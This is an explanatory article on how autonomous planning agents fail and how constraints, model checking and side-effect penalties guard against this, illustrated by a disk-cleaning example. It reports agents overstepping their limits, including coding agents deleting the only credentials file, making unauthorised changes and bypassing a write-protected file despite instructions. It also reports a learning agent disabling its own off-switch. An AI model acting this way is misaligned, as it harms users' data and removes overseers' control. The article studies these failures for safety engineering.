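# Failure modes of autonomous planning agents and the safeguards against them

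## What a planning agent does and where it can fail

A planning agent selects a sequence of actions to reach a goal and carries them out. The goal may be physical, such as having a robot fetch an object from another room, or digital, such as freeing space on a disk. Engineers have built such agents since about 1970. Early agents searched through symbolic descriptions of what each action does. Many current ones are language-model agents, in which a large language model (a neural network that generates text) chooses the actions, usually as calls to software tools. Both designs follow the same cycle, and a fault can occur at any step.

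### The loop

The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, divides the agent into two parts. The planning part chooses and orders actions by predicting their results. The acting part turns each action into commands, reacts to events, and monitors progress by comparing predicted changes with observed ones and deciding whether to attempt a recovery. A robot told to bring an object to a room can plan to navigate, fetch and deliver before it moves, but it can't tell what kind of door is in the way until it gets there. Planning and acting therefore alternate until the task ends. The textbook adds that making minor mistakes and retrying often takes less effort than the modelling needed to avoid them. This is sensible advice for a task like opening a door, but not for actions that can't be undone.

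To predict the results of its actions, an agent needs an action model, which describes what each action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). People often write these models by hand. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of work and that a model suited to one environment may not suit the next. An agent that can learn builds or corrects the model from experience.

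### States, actions and plans

The usual notation for action models goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, represented a state of the world as a set of logical statements. An action has a name, a precondition that must hold before the agent can apply it, and two lists of effects. The add list names the statements that become true, and the delete list names those the agent can no longer count on. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. In the simplified form now common, where preconditions and goals are plain sets of statements, the state that follows from applying action *a* in state *s* is

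γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a scenario that can serve as the example for most of the discussion of what goes wrong. A user instructs a software robot to bring disk use below 90%. The robot succeeds, but inspection then reveals that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without copying them to tape. Three actions are enough to reproduce this failure. Suppose the disk is 94% full and one folder, *papers*, takes up six of those percentage points.

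| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| load-tape | DriveEmpty | TapeLoaded | DriveEmpty |
| archive(papers) | OnDisk(papers), TapeLoaded | OnTape(papers) | nothing |
| delete(papers) | OnDisk(papers) | Below90 | OnDisk(papers) |

The initial state is {OnDisk(papers), DriveEmpty} and the goal is {Below90}. Loading the tape, archiving the folder and deleting it ends in {TapeLoaded, OnTape(papers), Below90}. Deleting the folder straight away ends in {DriveEmpty, Below90}. Both plans are correct, and a planner that prefers short plans returns the second.

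The notation can also hide the damage an action does. Nilsson and Fikes faced the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves alone. They listed only what an action changes and assumed that every other statement stays true, which saves a great deal of search. But suppose the initial state also contains Recoverable(papers), and whoever wrote the delete action forgot to put that statement on its delete list. The planner's state will still list the papers as recoverable after it has deleted the only copy.

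Weld and Etzioni assumed, as is standard in classical planning, that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly its predicted effects. The papers disappear even under these assumptions, so better prediction alone would not have prevented the loss.

### The same loop with a language model

A language-model agent has no explicit code for most of these parts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, works. The surrounding program, or harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a text prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message to the user, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can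 lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The tool list is the closest thing here to an action model. Codex's shell tool has a name, a short description ("Runs a shell command and returns its output") and parameters such as the command, working directory and time limit, but it doesn't specify preconditions or effects. The agent can use it to archive, delete or overwrite a folder, but must rely on the model's training and the prompt to know what each command requires and changes. STRIPS tests for success by using a theorem prover to check whether the goal follows from the final state, whereas the Codex loop stops when the model stops calling tools, whether or not disk use has fallen.

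Some tools come with slightly more information. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets suppliers attach four yes-or-no hints indicating whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool deals with anything outside a closed domain. Under the standard, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. The receiving software must also treat hints from untrusted servers as unreliable, because a tool marked read-only may still delete files. Even accurate hints provide only a limited action model. For example, the label "destructive" doesn't distinguish deleting the papers before they are copied to tape from deleting them afterwards.

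*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models plan. Another language model graded the plans themselves, apart from their execution. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, GPT-5 did best, with 74.5% of its plans correct; 16.4% violated an explicit instruction or constraint. When GPT-5 had to choose only the next one to three actions and could see earlier tool results, constraint violations fell to 5.9%, but logical errors, such as a missing prerequisite, rose from 6.3% to 16.3%. The two settings used different tasks, so this comparison is only approximate. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are stronger.

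Sun and colleagues removed a tool that each task needed, so the correct response was to decline. GPT-5 declined 75% of these tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16%. A symbolic planner with a finite number of states can prove that no plan exists by checking them all. A language model has to judge whether a plan exists, and if it wrongly judges that one does, it will continue with a task it should have declined.

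### Four failures of one disk-cleaning job

The original deletion achieved the agent's goal but broke a condition nobody had written down. Such damage is harder to detect when it results from two actions together. Suppose the agent moves the papers into a scratch folder and later empties that folder. The move loses nothing, and emptying a scratch folder normally loses nothing of value because people keep only temporary files there. Together the two actions destroy the only copy of the papers, but a check applied to each action separately will pass both.

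Now suppose the agent looks for the set of files whose removal frees enough space with the least inconvenience. Forty candidate files have 2⁴⁰ subsets, about 1.1 trillion, and checking them all at a million per second takes nearly thirteen days. If the disk is still filling, other programs will start failing to write long before the search finishes, so even a sound plan may come too late.

The careful three-step plan can also go wrong. Suppose the tape runs out halfway through the archive step, the command returns without an error, and the agent deletes the folder. The agent's record contains OnTape(papers), but the tape holds only half the folder. Engineers call this kind of error latent because it blocks no action when it occurs and becomes apparent only later, if at all.

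An agent that learns can undo its own precautions. For example, an agent might delete files every week after archiving them to tape. If nobody asks for an archived file for a year, it might drop the archive step. Each run would then be faster, with no visible harm until somebody needed a deleted file. An engineer may well have checked the original plan, but the agent no longer uses it.

| Failure | Where it arises | Safeguards |
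|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plan or combination of actions | Planning: the goal or the action model omits a harm, or checks cover only single actions | Constraints that the agent must respect whatever its goal; model checking (an automatic search of all states a plan can reach); run-time enforcement (checking each action just before execution and blocking or changing those that break a rule) |
| Late plan | Planning: the search outlasts the time available | Anytime algorithms, which the agent can stop at any moment and which give better answers the longer they run; a safe reaction for use while planning continues |
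| Unnoticed failure | Execution and monitoring: the world departs from the state the agent predicted | Execution monitoring (comparing what happens with what the plan requires); stopping, undoing and replanning |
| Bad learning | Learning: a change to the plan or the action model removes a property that someone had checked | Reverification (checking the property again after the change); limits on what the agent may change |

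Weld and Etzioni's remedy belongs in the top row. Their planner checks each action against a standing constraint, such as never deleting a file without a copy on tape, and either archives the file first or refuses to delete it. This prevents the one-step deletion but not the failure with the half-written tape, because there the constraint is satisfied according to the agent's own record. Backups and requests for confirmation apply to more than one row. A sound backup limits the loss from a deletion whatever its cause, but it does not help when a plan arrives late.

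### Stating what must never happen and what must follow

A safeguard needs a more specific target than "do no harm". In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) discussed Weld and Etzioni's appeal to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which says a robot may not injure a human being. She noted that the law is too general to implement, so developers have to turn it into testable properties of a system, such as "Never delete a user's file." She focused on two classes of property and wrote them in temporal logic, a logic for describing sequences of events.

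An invariance property requires that an event p never happens. It is written □¬p, where □ means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". A response property requires that whenever a trigger p occurs, a response q follows within some finite time. It is written □(p → ◇q), where ◇ means "eventually". A plan has either property only if every sequence of actions it allows satisfies that property.

In Gordon's example, three agents work on a planet. A far rover collects samples, an intermediary rover carries them, and a lander sends data to Earth. The intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, which is the invariance property □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), with ∧ for "and". Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive, which is the response property □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive). Each agent's plan has only two or three states, yet Gordon expected most readers to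 find it difficult or impossible to see whether the combined plan meets either requirement. She used a model checker to verify that it meets both.

The disk agent needs properties of each class. It should never delete a file that has no copy on tape: □¬(delete(f) ∧ ¬OnTape(f)). If it uncompresses a file to search it, it should eventually compress the file again: □(uncompress(f) → ◇compress(f)).

The two classes need different kinds of checking. A forbidden deletion breaks the invariance property at a definite moment, so a program that inspects each action can block it. No finite record of events can show that the response property has been broken, because the agent might still compress the file next. Finding a violation requires analysing the plan for a loop that the agent could repeat forever without compressing the file. Even for invariance properties, Gordon saw a drawback in relying on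 run-time checks, because they stop the action but don't ensure that the rest of the plan still serves the goal.

### Adaptive, predictable and timely

Gordon wanted agents that were simultaneously adaptive, predictable and timely. An adaptive agent changes its plans when it meets conditions its designer did not foresee. A predictable agent keeps to properties specified beforehand, and a timely one responds fast enough to be useful.

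Adaptation brings side effects nobody has checked, so the agent needs a fresh check after every adaptation. Checking takes time, and the emergency that prompted the adaptation may still be under way. Giving up one requirement makes the other two much easier to meet. If an agent never learns, people can check its plan before deployment without time pressure, and if it has no guarantees to keep, it can adapt at once.

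Checking time depends heavily on the number of agents, because the number of joint states in the combined plan is the product of the agents' individual state counts. The rovers and the lander have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, while ten agents with ten states each have ten billion. Gordon mentions reduction techniques that had handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states, but many suited only restricted cases and few ran without human help. Her own approach was to verify a plan before deployment and again after each change, with shortcuts for changes that cannot break a given property.

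Gordon's warning example dates from 1991. In her account, the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to New York's overloaded power grid to help. A local overload followed, AT&T lost its own power, its regional network broke down, and the failure spread to communications across the country and to air traffic control. People made this adjustment by hand, without a software agent, but Gordon expected software to take over more such adjustments.

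### Other ways of sorting the failures

Recent taxonomies written for language-model agents mostly sort failures by something other than the step of the loop where they occur. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that probes the company's systems for weaknesses, published one in April 2025, based on its own tests, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures (a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity) from safety failures (often harm to users or society), and failures peculiar to agents from those already familiar in other AI systems. These divisions help an organisation see which of its existing defences still apply, but they don't show which step failed. The papers are lost whether the planner omitted the archive step, the tape ran out or the agent learned to skip archiving, but each case needs a different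 repair.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes closer. The researchers object to listing prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) alongside unauthorised access, because the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. They label each incident by source, failure mode and real-world harm. Their failure modes include flawed planning, high-stakes action without confirmation or backups, uncritical trust in a tool's output, and wasteful execution. The reckless deletion and the half-written tape therefore get different labels. A late plan has to be labelled as wasteful execution or failure to act, and no label covers a sound plan that learning has spoiled.

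The laboratory's successor, *AgentDoG2* (2026), keeps the three dimensions and expands them to 18 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. It adds three scenarios for long tasks: covert manipulation of the agent's goal, violations of authority and obligation, and loss of control without any attacker. Some additions match the properties above quite closely. For example, an agent that opens temporary access and never revokes it violates a response property. The taxonomy also covers part of the learning problem, through poisoned memories and out-of-date permissions. Its closest match to the late plan is an agent that continues after exhausting its budget. The accompanying test set of 1,000 recorded runs averages about 49 tool calls per run, compared with averages of 1.5 to 7 for the earlier sets in the researchers' comparison.

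*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the kind of trust that fails: safety, alignment, transparency, privacy or governance. An agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old" is an alignment failure, and a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service is a safety failure. The scheme covers questions that the agent's loop leaves out, such as whether an auditor can reconstruct a decision and who is liable for it, but like Microsoft's scheme, it does not show an engineer which step to repair.

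Sorting failures by where they occur in the loop also has a gap, because it ignores intent. In the case study that accompanies Microsoft's taxonomy, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to extract data. The table above lists this as bad learning and doesn't mark it as an attack. Intent affects which safeguards work. Comparing a checksum of the folder with one of the copy will detect a copy cut short because the tape ran out, but an attacker who controls the archiving tool can make it return the right checksum.

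## Plans that reach the goal but cause damage on the way

A planner has no preference between final states that both satisfy the goal, so whether the papers survived did not affect the disk agent's choice. Precautions such as archiving take extra steps, so a planner that prefers short plans omits them and causes damage.

Weld and Etzioni also gave a physical example. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The user could add a clear road to the goal, but would have to remember to include this and every similar condition in each new command. It is easier to keep such conditions separate from the goals and apply them to every job.

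Weld and Etzioni settled on two restricted kinds of constraint that an ordinary planner can check while it builds a plan. They had first considered more powerful methods. A utility function, which scores every state of the world, could penalize a plan for losing files. But the agent would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also take too long.

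### Dont-disturb and restore

The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to create a new violation of condition C at any step. C may contain variables, such as f for "any file", and a substitution θ replaces them with particular objects. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after step j of a plan with n steps. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

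if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. The comparison is with the initial state, so the agent doesn't have to repair old violations. Suppose C requires that other people can't read any of a user's files. If one file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave it alone, but it must not expose another.

This also explains why dont-disturb constraints never contradict each other. An agent that does nothing creates no new violations, so the empty plan satisfies any set of them. Constraints of the usual form "C must hold", by contrast, can conflict, and no general procedure can decide whether a given set does. Even dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is legal. Weld and Etzioni read it as an order not to change the truth value of P for any object, which requires applying the definition to each half of the condition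 separately. Although dont-disturb constraints are always consistent, a long enough list may leave the agent with only the empty plan, unable to do anything useful.

Other changes do no harm as long as the agent reverses them by the end. The rule that the disk agent should compress a file again after searching it is an example. A plan satisfies restore(C), given a goal G, if for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

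Only the final state Wₙ counts here, and C may be false in that state if the goal requires it. For example, an agent told to uncompress a file need not compress it again.

Dont-disturb constraints override the goal, and the goal overrides restore constraints. People write dont-disturb constraints against losses so serious that they would rather the agent refused the job. A user who asks for disk space may not realise that the only way to get it is to destroy the papers. Somebody can fix an uncompressed file later, so refusing an order because of it would usually be worse than leaving the file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni wanted the agent to carry out the order even when the goal itself doesn't require a mess but every way of reaching it leaves one. Such a plan still violates the restore constraint under their formal definition, but their algorithm returns it anyway.

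### Testing each action before it enters the plan

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks for broken constraints whenever it is about to add an action, rather than building complete plans and discarding those that break one. For each constraint and each effect of the new action, a function called *violation* returns "true" if the effect would always break the constraint, "false" if it never could, and otherwise the condition under which it would. For example, given the effect ¬P and the constraint P ∨ Q ("P or Q"), it returns ¬Q, because making P false breaks the constraint only if Q is also false.

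For the disk agent, the constraint dont-disturb(OnTape(f) ∨ OnDisk(f)) requires that anything now on tape or disk stay on at least one of them. The planner needs Below90, which delete(papers) adds. The same action makes OnDisk(papers) false, so *violation* returns ¬OnTape(papers). The planner then has four possible repairs.

| Repair | When the planner can use it | Deleting the papers |
|---|---|---|
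| Disavow | The effect already holds in the initial state | Unavailable, because the papers start out on the disk |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition S, and the planner adds ¬S as a subgoal | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the folder |
| Evade | The effect breaks the constraint only if R holds, and the planner arranges for R to be false after the action | Available: R is ¬OnTape(papers), so the papers must be on tape |
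| Refuse | Always; the planner drops the action and looks for another way | Necessary only if the agent can't archive the papers |

Confrontation suits actions that cause damage only under certain conditions. For example, moving a file overwrites another file only if the destination folder already contains one with the same name. The planner can keep the move and add a subgoal that the name be free in that folder.

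To evade the harm from deletion, the planner works backwards. Deleting a folder from disk doesn't affect the tape, so OnTape(papers) must hold before the deletion if it is to hold afterwards. The action archive(papers) adds this condition but needs TapeLoaded. The action load-tape adds TapeLoaded and needs only an empty drive. The planner also tests these two actions and finds nothing to repair. Archiving needs the folder on disk, so it must come before the deletion. The finished plan loads the tape, archives the papers and then deletes them. If the drive were broken, the planner would have to refuse the deletion, and if nothing else could free enough space, the agent would have to refuse the user's request.

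The constraint still protects the papers after they are deleted from disk. If the agent later considers erasing the tape, *violation* returns ¬OnDisk(papers), which by then is true, so the planner must first copy the papers back to disk or leave the tape alone.

Each test takes O(ec) time, so its running time grows at most in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of statements the action makes true or false and c is the number of elementary statements in the constraint when written in a standard logical form. In the example, e and c are both two, so the test needs about four comparisons.

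The search as a whole has no such bound. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which sometimes speeds up planning. But it can also rule out all the short plans, forcing the planner to search much deeper for a safe one, and it may never halt. Weld and Etzioni were considering planners that search through unfinished plans. If no safe plan exists, such a planner may keep adding actions without establishing that none exists, because even a world with few states allows plans of any length. For example, an agent can compress and uncompress the same file forever.

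The planner handles tidiness in a second phase. Once it has a safe plan, it tests each effect against the restore constraints and adds a clean-up goal for each condition the plan would leave broken. Clean-up can also make a mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests the new actions too. If it runs out of ways to reach a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. The first phase may choose an action whose mess can't be cleaned up, even when a cleaner alternative exists. Weld and Etzioni didn't find this in the cases they studied, because most actions in software and kitchens can be undone. Actions that can't be undone cause more trouble when a plan fails halfway and the agent has to recover.

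### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a plan is safe holds only within the agent's model of the world. In the half-written tape example, an action didn't have its predicted effect. Other people's actions can be just as damaging. If a colleague revises one of the papers after the agent archives the folder but before it deletes it, the revision is lost, even though the agent's record shows that the constraint was met. Incomplete knowledge is easier to handle in this example, because an agent that doesn't know whether a folder is on tape can archive it again. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important assumptions to weaken are that the world is static and that the agent has complete information.

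They also considered extending the constraints to actions by others, so that the agent would protect people from their own mistakes. But an agent that doesn't know what a user is trying to do might tidy up while the user is still working. They guessed that users would find such vigilance "extremely annoying".

Even with a perfect model, somebody has to write the list of constraints. A constraint that protects files does not protect a colleague's running job or the last free tape. Yes-or-no constraints also work poorly for resources that the agent may use in moderation. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, as Weld and Etzioni put it, and the question is how many. Requiring the agent to break as few as possible could force it to compare every plan that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni's test also covers only plans built by a planner that applies it, so a plan from another source needs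 a separate check, such as model checking.

### Penalties that need no list

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without the list. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect numerical rewards. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent's actions put other states of the world out of reach. If s is the current state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing, the penalty is

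d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x in the set S, and R(s; x) measures from 0 to 1 how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the disk agent has three more commands, which unload the tape, erase it and copy the papers back to disk. Three facts now describe the world: whether the tape is loaded, whether the papers are on disk and whether they are on tape. This makes eight states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. If it deletes the papers without copying them first, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 6/8. If it archives the papers first, it can still reach all eight and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore makes archiving the better plan, even if nobody specified that the papers matter.

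Without the three extra commands, the careful plan scores worse than the reckless deletion. The original three actions can produce six states. The agent can still reach two of them after the reckless deletion, but only one after the careful plan, because it can't unload the tape or retrieve the papers. The penalty is therefore 4/6 for the reckless deletion and 5/6 for the careful plan. The formula gives every lost state the same weight, and it can fail if the model lacks an undo command, just as a list of constraints fails if one is missing.

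Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a constraint because a general ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, however much the user wanted one. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for breaking eggs, but it can also outweigh a penalty for destroying papers. A constraint against disturbing the papers would rule that out whatever the reward.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could perform a set of other tasks, rather than changes in which states it can reach. The tasks needn't resemble anything the user cares about. In a small grid world, as few as five randomly generated tasks were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. A version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled its own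 off-switch, because the penalty covered effects only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

Both methods depend heavily on the baseline, and the do-nothing baseline has a known flaw called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. If that deviation carries a penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

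A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for a change and gains nothing by undoing it. This also removes the incentive to clean up. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent opens a door on its way to the store, and a stepwise penalty gives it no reason to shut the door again, which a restore constraint would require. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concluded that no existing baseline prevents the bad kind of offsetting while allowing the good kind. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that undoing an old change can cause severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it. The same objection applies to restore constraints in long jobs.

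### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually receive constraints as text, if at all. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a close modern counterpart of the disk example. A user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last, *.env.old*, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted *.env.old*. Qu and colleagues link this behaviour to real losses of company databases in 2025 and 2026.

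*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents cause such damage while reaching the goal. For each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, it lists the changes that the request authorises, rather than the forbidden ones as Weld and Etzioni did. Nearly any other change counts as damage. A program replays the agent's tool calls and checks separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it made unauthorised changes. Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change.

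That figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two match the description. The agent should ask before acting on these, but the benchmark counts the goal as met regardless. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is probably the better estimate of how often damage accompanies real success. Success rates were a poor guide to damage. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. On a subset of tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut the damage by 52–71% in three models, but also lowered the share of goals reached by 13–17 percentage points.

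Many side effects are more untidy than destructive. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents created unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks and modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks.

Several experiments tested whether stating the missing constraint helps. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios, each with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% for the coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% for the same agent running GLM-4.6. They had picked these scenarios by hand and treat the increase as an upper limit. When they also varied the wording, files and distractions, the increase for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

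Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. One request was to remove stale files from a range of experiments, but it didn't specify whose files the agent could delete. The agents then repeated the tasks with an added sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and, where relevant, software component.

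| Agent | Tasks with out-of-scope changes: original request | With scope stated | Correct final state: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 128 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 of 128 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 of 128 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agents proposed under the original requests, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. Even a more capable model would have had to guess those rules or ask about them. Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete, but a user's own list seldom will be.

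Agents often guess instead of asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on 69 families of system-administration tasks, varying how clear the instructions are while keeping the environment and the safe action fixed. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Hints about how much damage an action could do barely reduced how readily the agents acted.

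Agents sometimes fail to check information that is available to them. In one task from *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), agents were asked to run a script that tidies a directory, and the directory contained two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and it deleted all the files. Across 90 desktop tasks and nine models, agents showed an intention to pursue the goal regardless of safety, context or feasibility in 80.8% of runs and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026) generated coding scenarios designed to elicit unauthorised actions and reports such actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, based on about 10,000 runs.

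Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a language model play the user from there. They ran three newer models through three situations each, for a total of 900 runs. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how far an agent overstepped its instructions, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about 70% of runs scored 1. The situation mattered more than the model, and depending on both, the particular misbehaviour that Lim and Neo were looking for occurred in 1% to 94% of runs.

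In one of their situations, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely when the project's standing instructions explicitly forbade it, but Kimi K3 continued. Weld and Etzioni's planner can't disregard a constraint in this way because it tests every action before adding it to the plan, whereas giving a language model a written instruction doesn't add such a test.

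## Actions that are safe alone but unsafe together

Weld and Etzioni's test stops a single agent from destroying the last copy of the papers, but two agents that both apply it can still lose them. Suppose the papers are on both disk and tape, and one agent clears disk space while another recycles old tapes. The disk agent finds a copy on tape and deletes the folder, while at the same moment the tape agent finds a copy on disk and erases the tape. Each action satisfied the constraint in the state its agent had read, but together they destroyed both copies.

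When one agent moves the papers into a scratch folder and later empties it, both steps are in one plan, so a checker that reads the whole plan can work out that emptying the folder will destroy the papers. With the disk and the tape, neither agent's plan is harmful on its own, so a checker can find the harm only by considering both agents together. A check on single actions misses the harm in both cases because it ignores the agent's earlier steps and what other agents are doing.

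### Three small plans and their product

Gordon's example of a lander and two rovers shows how to build a description that covers several agents. She writes each agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. At each time step, every agent chooses an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. The table below leaves out the lander's third state, in which it pauses, to make the example small enough to check by hand.

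| Agent | State | Allowed actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far rover | Collecting | Collect or deliver | Stays if it collects while the intermediary delivers; otherwise Delivering |
| Far rover | Delivering | Deliver | Collecting if the intermediary delivers; otherwise stays |
| Intermediary | Receiving | Receive | Delivering if the far rover delivers and the lander transmits; otherwise stays |
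| Intermediary | Delivering | Deliver | Receiving if the lander receives; stays if the lander transmits |
| Lander | Transmitting | Transmit | Receiving if the intermediary receives; stays if the intermediary delivers |
| Lander | Receiving | Receive | Transmitting if the intermediary receives; stays if the intermediary delivers |

The lander switches to receiving after a transmission, so the intermediary waits for one before it starts delivering. This timing keeps the two from clashing, but nobody could tell that from the intermediary's plan alone.

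The product of the three plans is an automaton whose states are triples, with one state from each plan. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states, or 12 if the lander can pause. If the far rover starts out collecting, the intermediary receiving and the lander transmitting, only five of the eight can occur.

| Joint state | Far rover | Intermediary | Lander | Next joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Collecting | Receiving | Transmitting | B if the far rover collects, D if it delivers |
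| B | Delivering | Receiving | Receiving | C |
| C | Delivering | Receiving | Transmitting | D |
| D | Delivering | Delivering | Receiving | E |
| E | Collecting | Receiving | Receiving | C |

The intermediary delivers only in state D, where the lander is receiving, so it never delivers during a transmission and the invariance property holds. Every run eventually cycles through C, D and E, and the lander receives in two of those states. A delivery by the far rover is therefore always followed by a reception, as the response property requires.

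### How a model checker finds a violation

A model checker automates this search. It builds the product, then negates the property by building a second automaton that recognises violations. For the invariance property, this automaton enters a bad state when the intermediary delivers during a transmission, and never leaves. For the response property, it enters a waiting state when the far rover delivers and the lander doesn't receive, and leaves when the lander next receives.

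The checker runs the violation automaton alongside the product and explores every combination of states that the agents can reach from the start. A single forbidden joint action breaks the invariance property. The agents can break the response property if they can go round a loop while the violation automaton stays in its waiting state. Searching for loops is enough because the number of states is finite, so any infinite run must revisit a state. If the search finds no violation, the property holds in every run. If it finds one, the checker returns the violating run as a counterexample.

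Suppose an engineer simplifies the intermediary's plan so that it starts delivering as soon as it has received something, without waiting for a transmission. Taken alone, the new rule looks more efficient. The checker would return this run:

1. From A, the far rover collects, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits. The agents reach B.
2. From B, the far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander receives. The intermediary now moves to Delivering, just as the lander moves to Transmitting.
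3. The intermediary delivers while the lander transmits, which the invariance property forbids.

After this, the intermediary keeps delivering until the lander receives, and the lander keeps transmitting until the intermediary stops delivering. Neither ever changes state, so the response property fails too. A counterexample is more useful to an engineer than a bare "no" because it gives the exact steps that lead to the fault.

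Checking too narrow a property can miss violations. Gordon's algorithm needs a deterministic automaton for violations, and the type it uses cannot express every violation of a response property, so she checked a narrower property that requires a response only to the first trigger. The two properties were equivalent in her experiments, but they are not in the simplified rover plan. There, the lander always receives in the same step as the far rover's first delivery or in the next one, so the narrower check passes even though later deliveries may never reach the lander.

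A model checker also needs a model that matches the world. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) addresses part of this problem by checking the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it. The method covers high-level decisions and leaves continuous control, such as an aircraft's autopilot, to other kinds of analysis and testing. It can show that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but not that the actions it chooses will be safe, because no model of the environment is exact. An agent that trusts the half-written tape would therefore pass.

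### The cost of adding agents

Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states, so ten agents with five states each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states. A program that examines a million joint states per second would need about ten seconds to check them all, and about three years for twenty such agents.

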